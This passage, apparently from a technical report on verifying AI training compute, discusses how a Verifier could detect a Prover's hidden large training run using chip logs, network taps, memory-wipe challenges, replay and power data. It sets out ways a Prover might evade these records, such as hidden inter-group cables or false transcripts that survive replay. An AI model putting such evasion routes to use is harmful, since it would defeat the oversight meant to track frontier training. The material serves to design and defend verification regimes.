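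The Prover could avoid the taps by keeping each run inside one group, but 256 H100s would need about 450 days at full speed to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP. It could also run a hidden cable between groups, but the chip logs would still record the weights as long as the firmware was sound. To escape both records, the Prover would have to defeat the chips and the taps during the same run.

Memory challenges could also help. The Verifier could require the machines' memory and disks to be filled with random numbers between declared jobs. A secret run could then continue only if its weights came back in from outside, past a tap or through a hidden channel. Half an hour of downtime on the 100,000-chip cluster would cost about $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour, though clearing the disks would take longer.

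Taps could also help when the Prover reports its true checkpoints with false data, which is hard to detect from chip logs. If taps had recorded gradients at random steps, the false data would have to reproduce those gradients as well as the weights. Producing such data would presumably be much harder, but nobody has tested this.

The Verifier would use replay to interpret chip logs, tapped traffic and detailed registers, so a false transcript that survived replay and matched every recorded value could defeat all three. Power measurements and reports from staff don't depend on replay, and staff might also reveal an attempt to sabotage the chips or taps.

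More kinds of record would also mean more false alarms, because each has its own faults. If four kinds each wrongly flagged an honest site in 1% of months, independently of one another, the site would face a false alarm in about 4% of months. But a second record can help inspectors tell cheating from a technical fault. If a stored shard no longer matches its logged hash, but the tapped traffic and the replay both fit the declared run, a damaged disk is the likelier explanation. If the taps instead recorded far more traffic than the declared run should have produced, inspectors would have good reason to open more chips in that cluster.
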